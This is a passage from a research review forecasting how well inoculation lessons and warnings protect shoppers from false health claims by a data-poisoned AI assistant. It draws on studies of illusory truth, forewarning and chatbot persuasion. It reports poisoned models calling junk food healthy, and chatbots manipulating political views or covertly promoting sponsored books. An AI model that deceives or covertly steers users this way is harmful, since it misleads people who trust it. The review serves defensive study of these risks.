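| Antibiotics and education | Before the attack | Belief | Smaller fall, but not clearly for antibiotics |
| Four health truisms | Before or after | Belief | Similar protection at both times |
| HPV vaccine | Before | Attitude | More favourable than controls |
| Agricultural biotechnology | Before | Attitude | More favourable among supporters, neutrals and opponents |
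| Vaccine conspiracy theories | Before or after | Intention to vaccinate an imagined child | Significant improvement only when read before |
| New Year resolutions | Before | Attitude, confidence and intention | No protection |

These results cover ratings and intentions, not whether inoculated people went on to choose differently, so a forecaster cannot use them to predict what the shopper will buy. The two trials that measured intentions also disagree, and what people intend for an imagined child may differ from what they decide for a real one.

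### Three kinds of product narrative

The effect of inoculating users will vary with what they believe before the assistant answers. A false narrative about a product can contradict a common belief, describe something unfamiliar, or confirm what users hope is true.

The poisoned model's claim that a burger and fries are nutritious contradicts a common belief. *Preempting Performance Challenges* uses "fast food is bad" as an example of a healthy attitude that persuasion can weaken, for instance when a famous athlete endorses a fast-food restaurant. McGuire's theory most clearly predicts protection in this case. But people often see fast-food advertising, so the belief is hardly a truism. It probably resembles the strong but familiar beliefs in Pryor and Steinfatt's study, for which a reminder of the reasons for them worked as well as a refutation.

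The false narrative may also persuade few people in this case, so inoculation would have little to prevent. The exception would be someone who has always "known" that fries are unhealthy but has never had to say why. If the assistant tells her that potatoes supply potassium and vitamin C, she may be persuaded as easily as the students were about toothbrushing. Asking users to explain their belief as well as rate it would help a forecaster identify such people.

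The oat bar is unfamiliar to the shopper. She probably believes that too much sugar is bad for her, but the assistant never disputes this. Strengthening that belief would help her only if the lesson also prompted her to check whether the bar is high in sugar, as a fact-based inoculation could.

The theory gives less reason to expect protection from the cherry-picking video. In Pryor and Steinfatt's study, only a refutation of the same arguments still protected uncertain beliefs after a week. The assistant's technique will be familiar from the video, but its arguments about slow energy and fibre will be new. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, however, conclude from later research that refuting different arguments works as well as refuting the same ones. But that research mostly concerns people defending a position on the topic, and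 the shopper has not formed one yet.

A remedy is different again because the user may want the false answer to be true. Suppose a man with painful knees photographs a bottle of supplements and asks whether they will help. If the model confidently says yes, he has no motive to resist, because that is the answer he hopes for. Zhou and Shen suggest that cancer patients may accept misinformation about treatments because it gives them hope. The inoculation is the message the man doesn't want to hear, and the theory predicts that he will defend his hope against it. Wood's results with opponents suggest that he could still change his mind, although an attitude to crop technology is much less personal than relief from pain.

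Belief shift can be badly misleading for such users. In this invented example, each person rates the statement "this supplement will help my knees" from 0 to 100:

| | Before the assistant's answer | After the answer | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without inoculation | 70 | 80 | 10 points |
| With inoculation | 55 | 70 | 15 points |

The inoculated man's belief shifts further, so he appears to have resisted less, but he ends 10 points less convinced because the inoculation lowered his hopes before he asked. For remedies, the final rating is the better main outcome. Fransen and colleagues recommend measuring belief before the treatment, after the treatment and after the attack, which would separate the inoculation's direct effect from any later resistance.

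The forecast for the oat bar should be slightly lower because the user has no belief to protect. Most of the original estimate came from the *Bad Vaxx* trials, which tested people on vaccines, and many participants probably already had a view on them. Wood's neutral participants showed about four-fifths of the effect found among supporters (0.18 compared with 0.22). Applying that ratio lowers the forecast from 5 points to about 4. This correction is rough, because the ratio could easily be chance and Wood's inoculation addressed the topic directly. But it is safer than making no correction, and the evidence on undecided people does not justify cutting the forecast to zero.

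## Allowing for repeated exposure to the same claim

The forecast so far assumes that the shopper encounters the assistant's claim only once. But she may have already read "wholesome oats" on the wrapper, may ask the assistant again next week, and may hear the same advice from a colleague who also asked it. The illusory truth effect suggests that each encounter makes the claim seem a little truer. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much repetition increases belief and whether it changes how well inoculation works.

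### How large the effect is

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, trace research on this effect to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants judged plausible trivia in three sessions, including false statements such as "the capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). They found repeated statements more credible in later sessions, whether or not the statements were true.

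Ye and colleagues pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for publication bias, repeating a claim raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The correction was needed because an earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies.

Many papers in this field also leave out figures that a meta-analysis needs. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it for this reason. Ye and colleagues estimated the missing figures, including the standard deviations for 136 results. When they tried high and low estimates, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, so the missing figures probably don't distort it much.

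The variation between results is a bigger problem for a forecaster. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, about one in five is zero or negative.

The usual study design may also overstate how much repetition affects the shopper. In 361 of the 366 results, the same participants rated repeated and new claims, so the repeated ones could feel easy by comparison. Hassan and Barber mixed old and new statements because they expected the contrast to make the effect easier to detect. The shopper is considering one claim about one bar, with no new claims to compare it with. The other five results came from studies in which one group rated repeated claims and another rated new ones. Their average effect was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. That interval is too wide to show that the effect is smaller in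 these studies, but it gives little assurance that it is as large.

### Rewording, warnings and labels

Ye and colleagues also compared the effect under different conditions.

| Condition | Effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 350 |
| Reworded with the same meaning (gist) | 0.63 | 16 |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
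| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| People only read or heard the claim at first | 0.47 | 73 |
| People did an unrelated task with it at first | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged its truth at first | 0.10 | 78 |
| Warning beforehand that some claims may be false | 0.34 | 163 |
| No such warning | 0.44 | 41 |
| Sign that this claim is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| No sign either way | 0.43 | 287 |
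| Sign that this claim is true | 0.70 | 33 |

An assistant words its answer differently each time, but these results give no reason to think that rewording weakens the effect. The figure is higher for reworded claims than for exact repetition, though it comes from only 16 results and the difference is not significant. If a model approves the bar one day and warns against it another, however, the user has not seen the same claim twice. A poisoned model is more consistent. At the lower dose, Qwen3-VL-8B called junk food healthy in 87% of answers, so about three in four users who asked twice would get the false answer both times if the answers were independent.

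The claim "This bar is a healthy everyday snack" is closest to the marketing claims, and Zajdler and Schnuerch list both product claims and health information among the material that shows the effect. The lower figure for headlines probably doesn't apply well to this snack claim. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious, and an assistant's answer doesn't look like one. Many headline studies also used items that people could already recognise as true or false.

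General warnings made no detectable difference after the analysis accounted for the other conditions. The disclaimer under the chat window is such a warning, so it probably won't stop repetition from making a claim more believable. However, Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before the first reading did reduce the effect. They also excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, so their average doesn't show whether inoculation would.

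Signs that a particular claim is false worked much better. On average they reversed the effect, so that people rated the repeated claim as less true than a new one. Feedback that the claim was wrong, an unreliable source and qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" all reduced the effect. Labels such as "disputed" made almost no difference, although only five results tested them. This reduces the concern that fact-based inoculation might spread the falsehood it refutes. If a shopper first reads that the oat bar is healthy in a message explaining why it isn't, they get a clear sign that the claim is false along with the claim. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections can work without strengthening the beliefs they repeat.

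### Products that do not exist

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, ran the experiments most like the oat-bar case. They wrote statements about products from invented brands, such as that the nutrients in Blofensir's product help reduce tiredness, so nobody could know whether they were true. They asked 61 people whether each statement sounded like advertising or a scientific study, and kept 120 statements that sounded equally like both.

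In the first experiment, 527 adults, nearly all native German speakers, each read 60 of these statements. A red frame marked some as advertising and a blue frame marked others as the results of studies, while the rest had no source. Half the participants saw three times as many advertisements as studies, and the other half saw the reverse. After about 50 seconds of arithmetic, everyone rated the truth of the 60 old statements and 60 new ones, all without labels, on a scale from 1 to 6.

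Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and a statement's original label made no significant difference. Repeated statements from advertising scored only slightly lower than the others (p = 0.052). A high share of advertising didn't make participants more suspicious of familiar statements either. Similarly, the shopper may know that "wholesome oats" is a sales pitch and still find the assistant's praise of the oats more convincing because they have already read that phrase.

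Bell and colleagues recruited 519 other people for the second experiment, which differed only in that participants rated the truth of each statement when they first read it. Ratings of repeated and new statements no longer differed significantly (p = 0.175), although the sample was large enough to detect quite a small difference. Participants also rated advertising statements as less true than the others, both at first and, by a small margin, in the later test.

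Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement sometimes store it with a mental tag of "true" or "false". When they see the statement again, they can recall the tag instead of relying on how easy the statement feels to process.

The researchers recruited separately for the reading and judging experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. But both samples came from the same online panel and had the same average age, and the pooled figures of 0.10 after a truth judgement and 0.42 to 0.47 without one are consistent with the result. The timing is a more serious limitation, because participants gave their final ratings within minutes of the first reading. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect returned after a week even though participants had judged truth at the start, and Ye and colleagues put the limit of the protection at about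 two days. An initial judgement might therefore protect the shopper for the rest of her trip but wear off before her next one.

### How often and how long ago

The pooled average covers claims that people had encountered only once before. To test the effect of more repetition, Hassan and Barber showed participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later, participants rated how true the statements were on a scale from 1 to 6.

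| Times seen a week earlier | Truth rating, first experiment | Truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first encounter added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52 in total, and the last 18 added only 0.09. Hassan and Barber describe the rise as logarithmic. The samples were small (51 and 57 people). The first session took about an hour, and Hassan and Barber acknowledge that boredom may have enlarged the effect by making participants less attentive.

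This pattern suggests that the assistant adds little to the shopper's belief in a claim she has heard all her life, such as "oats are good for you". The claim about this particular bar is new to her, so her first few encounters with it affect her belief most.

Repetition can also reduce belief when it looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which people read a newspaper interview where the founder of a microcredit scheme said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. More repetition made the statement more believable, but it also made readers trust the founder less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced belief. An assistant that called the bar healthy in every sentence might provoke the same suspicion. If the shopper hears the claim once each from the assistant, a colleague and a website, nobody appears to be trying to persuade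 her.

The delay between encounters matters too. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had UK adults sort 64 trivia statements by topic, then tested a different quarter of the statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later, each time alongside new ones. The final column below converts the differences among the 567 people they analysed to the shopper's scale, given that a scale from 1 to 7 covers six points.

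| Delay | Repeated minus new (scale from 1 to 7) | Equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 11 points |
| One day | 0.39 | 6.5 points |
| One week | 0.27 | 4.5 points |
| One month | 0.14 | 2 points |

Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline. Their averages were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer delays. But they mostly compared different studies, which also varied in their tasks and materials. Henderson and colleagues followed the same people for a month with the same kind of statement, so their study is the better guide to how quickly the effect fades. The protection from inoculation also fades, so waiting weakens both influences on the shopper.

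### Conclusions the assistant never stated

The shopper may infer things that are not stated in the assistant's four sentences. For example, if the bar is a sound choice for the afternoon, it presumably isn't full of sugar. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) tested whether seeing one claim changes belief in another that follows from it. Some participants saw the false statement that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. They later judged whether the race took place during the two world wars, which had not been mentioned to them.

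In all three experiments, participants rated claims as truer if they followed from what they had read and as less true if they contradicted it. In the second experiment, with 286 people, the effect on implied claims was about three quarters as large as the effect on repeated statements. The effects were weaker in the first and third experiments, with intervals that only just excluded zero.

Processing fluency alone does not easily explain the lower ratings for contradictions. Mikell and Powell describe an earlier experiment in which people responded faster to statements that contradicted something they had read, yet rated them as less true. The referential theory explains this better, because a contradiction does not fit the links that the first statement strengthened in memory. The false narrative could therefore make the correct account of the bar harder for the shopper to believe later.

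Judging whether a statement is true at first reading may not stop repetition from shifting belief in the claims it implies. In Mikell and Powell's first experiment, most participants took a true-or-false quiz in the exposure phase. The main comparison found no effect of repetition on the quiz statements, much as Bell and colleagues would predict, but belief in the implied claims still shifted. Participants may have wanted to be consistent with their quiz answers. The second experiment removed that pressure by asking how interesting the statements were instead of whether they were true, so it is still unclear whether judging a claim protects people from its implications.

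A trial that measures only whether the shopper thinks the bar is healthy could therefore miss part of the harm. The shopper might also come to believe that the bar is low in sugar, or that a similar bar from another brand is a good choice.

### Whether knowing better helps

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* reports that repetition raised belief even in claims that participants had the knowledge to reject. The researchers call this "knowledge neglect". Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only when people don't know the answer. The study compared two accounts of how people decide. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easy the claim feels to process only if they find nothing. In the second, they sometimes accept a claim because it feels easy to process, without consulting what they know.

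Suppose a user knows the right answer for 60% of claims and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. Repetition gives each claim a 20% chance of feeling easy enough to accept on that basis, whenever the user relies on ease at all. The formulas in Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, then give these results:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
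|---|---|---|
| New claims | 80% | 20% |
| Repeated claims, if knowledge comes first | 84% | 24% |
| Repeated claims, if ease comes first | 84% | 36% |

If the user relies first on what she knows, repetition makes her more likely to answer "true" but leaves the gap between true and false claims at 60 percentage points, so only her response bias changes. If she relies first on how easy the claim is to process, the gap shrinks to 48 points and her discernment gets worse.

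The original modelling favoured the account in which ease comes first, but the data came from only 39 people who judged 176 statements, according to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*. Schmidt and Heck varied the share of true statements in three new experiments. Their results also point to worse discernment. But they could not reject the response-bias account if people know different amounts about true and false statements, which is quite plausible.

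The dispute matters little for the oat bar, because the two accounts make the same prediction when the shopper has no knowledge of the product to neglect. It matters more when a poisoned model praises burgers and fries, which nearly every user already knows are unhealthy. If people rely on how easy a claim is to process before they consult what they know, hearing it repeatedly could wear down even a well-informed user's resistance.

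Strong views do not seem to prevent the effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people who accepted the scientific consensus, and the researchers wrote in Nieman Lab that a single repetition was enough. Prior knowledge still influences how much belief changes. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) found that repetition increased belief in all kinds of statements, but most for ambiguous ones. Claims about the oat bar are ambiguous in this way, because an untrained person could believe either answer.

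### Does asking count as judging?

Judging truth at first exposure nearly removes the effect, so it matters whether the shopper does this when she asks, "Is this healthy?"

A shopper who asks the assistant whether a bar is healthy might plausibly form her own verdict as she reads the answer, because she has treated the question as open, unlike someone who scrolls past an advertisement. In the second experiment by Bell and colleagues, having to give a verdict was apparently enough to protect participants, even though none of them could have known anything about Blofensir. Forming a verdict might protect the shopper in the same way.

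But she has asked the assistant for the verdict, whereas participants in the experiments had to reach one on their own. People who ask an assistant about food often do so because they don't want to work it out in the shop. If she simply accepts "a sound choice for the afternoon", she has received a sign that the claim is true, and Ye and colleagues found their largest average effect, 0.70, for claims that came with such signs. The difference from claims with no sign did not hold under every assumption about the missing data.

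Even judging the claim for herself might not protect a user. Remembering her verdict keeps her from mistaking ease of processing for truth, but if the false narrative convinces her, she will remember judging it true and will keep making the same mistake. The assistant gives reasons for its claims, whereas the product statements in Bell and colleagues' experiments were bare assertions. In Mikell and Powell's quiz, participants called 72% of the statements true on first reading, although half were false.

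Most users therefore seem to let the assistant judge the claim rather than judge it themselves, so a forecaster should not assume they have the protection found in the laboratory. A user who commits to an answer before reading the assistant's would be an exception. Participants in the planned oat-bar test must do this, because they rate the claim "this bar is a healthy everyday snack" before they ask. Repetition may therefore affect them less over the next day or two than it affects shoppers who never gave a rating.

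### When an AI system does the repeating

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a false claim more after an AI assistant repeats it to them. Repetition studies on simulated social media users, such as *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), cannot show what people would believe. PsyPost's *conversational ai can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than a misleading summary did. This suggests conversation can be a powerful way to deliver a falsehood, but the experiment did not test repetition.

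The closest evidence from human studies is about social media posts. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the pandemic. They reworded the messages with ChatGPT, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied while keeping most of the meaning. In an experiment, 1,200 people saw the reworded posts, identical copies of one post, or unrelated posts.

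Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief overall. On a six-point scale, the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points (interval −0.02 to 0.29). In an exploratory analysis, the increase was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. Compared with people who saw unrelated posts, those who saw the reworded posts also thought that more of the public agreed with the campaign's story. Identical copies had no significant effect on perceived agreement, but their effect also did not differ significantly from that of the reworded posts.

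The overall result is weak evidence that an AI system would fail to increase belief in a claim about an oat bar by repeating it. Average belief in the campaigns' exact claims was only about 2.5 out of 6, and many participants had firm political reasons to accept or reject them. Dash and colleagues note that repetition has the strongest effect on claims whose truth is uncertain.

The finding on perceived agreement may be more relevant. A poisoned model could give thousands of people slightly different versions of the claim that the bar is healthy, and some of them might mention it to friends or post about it. A shopper who hears it from three people could reasonably take it as three separate opinions, although all three asked the same assistant.

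### An allowance for repetition

Repetition should hardly change the forecast for the oat-bar test. The forecaster assigns shoppers to the two videos at random, so both groups will on average have read "wholesome oats" equally often. Earlier exposure then raises the ratings in both groups and has little effect on the difference between them, so the forecast stays at about 4 points. The forecast might be somewhat lower for a product that people already hear about constantly, since the briefing by Guo and colleagues helped mainly with unfamiliar topics.

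Repetition matters more for how misled people end up outside the test. Henderson and colleagues' trivia study implies an effect of 6.5 points after one day, which is a sensible starting figure but needs reducing because the shopper is not comparing old claims with new ones. Scaling it by the ratio between the two designs in the meta-analysis (0.17 to 0.38) gives about 3 points, with a plausible range of 0 to 7. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, nine encounters had about 1.8 times the effect of one, which would raise the allowance to about 5 points for a claim the shopper meets repeatedly.

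Forecasters can't rely on asking users how often they have met a claim. Repetition also makes people believe they knew the information all along, according to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*. A shopper who first read about the bar's slow-release energy in last week's answer may sincerely say she has always known about it.

Suppose the assistant's answer moves belief by 20 points without inoculation and by 16 with it, and repetition later adds 5 points in both groups, for totals of 25 and 21. Inoculation still reduces the shift by 4 points, but that is now 16% of the shift instead of 20%. An inoculated shopper who keeps seeing the claim is also slightly more misled than an uninoculated one who read it once. The calculation assumes that inoculation doesn't weaken the effect of repetition itself. The results for general warnings make that assumption reasonable, but it could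 be wrong for a video that taught people to reject the claim outright on first reading.

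## Checking what the user believes about the source

The forecast of 4 points rests mostly on trials in which people had good reason to suspect someone's motives. A lesson on manipulation draws attention to manipulators, and a misleading post usually has an author who wants something. But the shopper expects help from the assistant she asked. If a poisoned model answers her falsely, nobody in the conversation appears to gain, and even the assistant's developer may not know that anything is wrong. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of people's resistance depends on suspecting a motive, and whether they suspect one behind an AI assistant's answers.

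### What people know about persuaders

Consumer researchers call people's understanding of persuasion "persuasion knowledge". *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Consumers use this knowledge to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller. For instance, a shopper who knows that a manufacturer printed "wholesome oats" on the wrapper to sell the bar can discount the phrase.

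This knowledge helps only when something brings it to mind. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how accessible those motives are and how much mental capacity people have to spare. The shopper is in a hurry, so she has little capacity to spare. The obvious motive belongs to the manufacturer, but it is less accessible when the assistant praises the oats in its own words, because the claim no longer looks like the manufacturer's.

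Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, identifies a related problem with applying inoculation to AI. The classic theory assumes an outside persuader, but an AI system that misleads its users generally has no intent to manipulate them. Its errors can come from training that rewards answers users like. Komissarov argues that people would learn more from being fooled by an AI system in a safe setting than from being told that such systems make mistakes, but says this use of inoculation is untested.

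Data poisoning is a mixed case because the attacker has a motive, but the user sees only an assistant that sounds the same as usual.

### Warnings without a refutation

Older research on forewarning shows that suspicion can reduce persuasion without any refutation. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, excluded inoculation studies and pooled experiments in which researchers warned people, at most 15 minutes ahead, of a message that would contradict their views. In 17 studies, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received the same message without a warning, or 0.42 if true effects vary between studies. That is at least as large as the 0.3 from the *Bad Vaxx* trials. But the warnings did not stop persuasion altogether. In seven studies, warned people still finished 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message than people who had received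 neither warning nor message.

Warnings had the opposite effect before the message arrived. Across 20 studies, warned people moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument agree early to avoid feeling gullible. The shift was 0.71 standard deviations when the warning described the source as an expert and about zero when it described a peer, although only three studies used a peer. A trial that takes its first rating after such a warning could therefore have a distorted baseline. The oat-bar test should mostly avoid this problem because the cherry-picking video contains no warning that anyone will praise an oat bar.

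The effect of a warning also depends on personal stake and distraction, which both matter in a shop. Six experiments varied how much the issue affected participants personally, and in five, warnings produced more resistance when it affected them more. In one from 1979, the effect was 1.32 standard deviations for people with a personal stake and 0.17 for the others. Three experiments included a distracting task between the warning and the message. Without the distraction, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.69 to 1.57 standard deviations, but distracted participants showed no resistance. Most of these groups had 10 to 40 people, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Still, a snack is a minor matter and a supermarket is full of distractions, so the average of 0.38 is probably too high for the shopper. It may be about right, or even too low, for a pregnant woman asking about a drug.

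### A general warning before a political chat

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that any developer could display. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans rated their views on a political topic, chatted with a model told to change those views, and rated them again. In the first experiment, 1,992 participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some and emotional appeals with others. In the second, 1,216 participants each discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's first answer, but for people near the middle of the scale, the direction of its argument was random.

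Before the chat, a randomly assigned group in each experiment read a general warning, about 50 words long, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It added that models sometimes make unintended mistakes and may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus the exact position the model would argue for.

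On average, the warnings cut the shift in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points on a 0-to-100 scale, which just missed statistical significance, and the specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points. Although each estimate is uncertain by more than 3 points either way, naming the direction of persuasion had no detectable added effect. This is good news for the shopper, because no developer can tell her in advance what a poisoned model will say.

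The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.06 points, while views in the control groups shifted by an average of 8.42 points, which gives a reduction of only 24%. The two percentages probably differ because the calculations weight the topics and the two experiments differently. Dividing by the control groups' shift is also questionable because some of that shift was not persuasion. People whose first answer was unusually high by chance would tend to give a lower second answer, and the model was arguing in that direction. Excluding this movement would make the percentage reduction larger. For a new topic, a reduction of 25% to 50% is a reasonable starting range.

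Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 relative to the control groups, which was not significant, and the interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted at manipulation. But a person can keep their general opinion of AI and still give less weight to a particular correct answer. Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on people who were talking to an accurate, balanced assistant. They also caution that the warning might work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes, and "this bar is healthy" is closer to a factual belief.

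The last part of the warning, about emphasising one side, is close to a one-sentence lesson on cherry-picking. Participants read about honest mistakes, hidden motives and selective evidence together, so the experiments can't show which of these made them more resistant.

### Knowing that it is an AI and knowing what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, came closer to isolating the motive. In July 2026, shortly before a European Union rule began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and the rest saw the same notice plus a card that stated the chatbot's aim, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been instructed to hide the aim.

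Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points with the card. The AI notice had no meaningful effect even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. This is probably because it told them nothing new, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. The card reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. People who saw it also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. This fits persuasion knowledge theory, although the researchers measured these reactions after measuring attitudes, so they cannot show that one led to the other.

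Participants in all three groups believed the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Even those without a label could have guessed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, yet stating this plainly still halved its influence. The shopper has no such hint about her assistant, so she is even less likely to identify a motive behind it on her own.

Labelling written messages as AI-generated also made little difference to how persuasive they were. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy such as paying college athletes. They chose issues on which people were likely to have weak opinions, which makes the experiment more like the unfamiliar oat bar case. Participants read that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written the message,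 or read nothing about its author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), and it didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages before the experiment, so it does not test whether a label helps readers catch false messages. But it gives no reason to expect that a line identifying the assistant as an AI would protect the shopper, who already knows that.

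### A bookseller that hides its interest

The trial closest to shopping gave a much less encouraging result for warnings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, using either a search page or one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The system marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

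| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

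Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants scored zero, and only 22.3% of those who faced open persuasion without labels reported any bias.

Participants picked sponsored books far more often only when the model argued for them; the chat format by itself made little difference. With a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and labels marking those products throughout, the share of participants who picked one fell by just 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

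That result does not prove that the warning was useless. The published standard errors imply an interval for its effect from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point. Active persuasion had raised the rate 34.4 points above that for the chatbot with neutral descriptions, so the warning removed an estimated 17% of that increase and could have removed about a third. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled condition in January and the labelled one in February, so differences between the two samples may have affected the comparison. The warning had less effect in this trial than in the political one, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of "half" with "nothing" suggests.

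Participants could also give up their book for one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, so people who had followed the chatbot valued their choice about as much as the others. After the researchers revealed the full scheme, the share who kept their book dropped by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. Salvi and colleagues infer that these people learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

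### How both results could hold

The political experiments and the bookshop differ in at least four ways that could explain why a warning worked better in one than in the other.

| Difference | Political chats | Bookshop | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Rating of an attitude | Choice of a product | Untested |
| Scope | One claim or issue | Many books | Untested |
| Opinion to defend | Usually | Rarely | Some evidence against |
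| Content of the warning | The model may manipulate | Some products are promoted | Partly tested, in politics only |

A person who distrusts a political chatbot can leave her rating unchanged, but a customer who distrusts a bookselling chatbot still has to pick a book. Picking a sponsored book was not a mistake in this trial, and she might discount the chatbot's praise and still like that book best. If this explanation is right, a warning could reduce the shopper's belief that the bar is healthy but hardly affect whether she buys it.

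The number of options changes where the persuasion takes place. In a chat about the death penalty, a suspicious user knows which claim to doubt. The bookselling models did much of their persuading through the other books, which they described flatly or with caveats. These two habits had the strongest association with customers picking a sponsored title, but this is a correlation because the models chose when to use them. A "Sponsored" label draws attention to the promoted book and away from the neglected ones. The shopper's question about one bar is more like the political chat. If she photographed a whole shelf and asked for the healthiest snack, the bookshop study would be the better comparison.

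Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant sign that revealing the chatbot's aim worked better or worse depending on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. This is evidence against the idea that a warning works by giving people permission to keep the opinion they started with. If warnings did work that way, they would leave the shopper unprotected, because she has no opinion of the bar. But the participants were judging public policies, and someone with a middling view of a tax may still know more about it than the shopper knows about the bar.

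The wording of the warning is the best-supported explanation, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly varied whether people learned the chatbot's aim. A "sponsored" label gives more information than a bare AI label but less than a full statement of intent. It reveals that someone paid, but not that the model will praise one book and undersell the others. In some chats, the models presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels without recognising the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. None of these trials tested this directly by giving the political warning to bookshop customers.

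### Lessons beforehand and alerts during the chat

A longer lesson might do more than a warning that takes seconds to read. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had US adults play a language model in training for about 15 minutes. Players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. The game also showed them how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 people in the analysis then talked to a chatbot, with no real money at stake. The chatbot asked for a charity donation, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring some over others.

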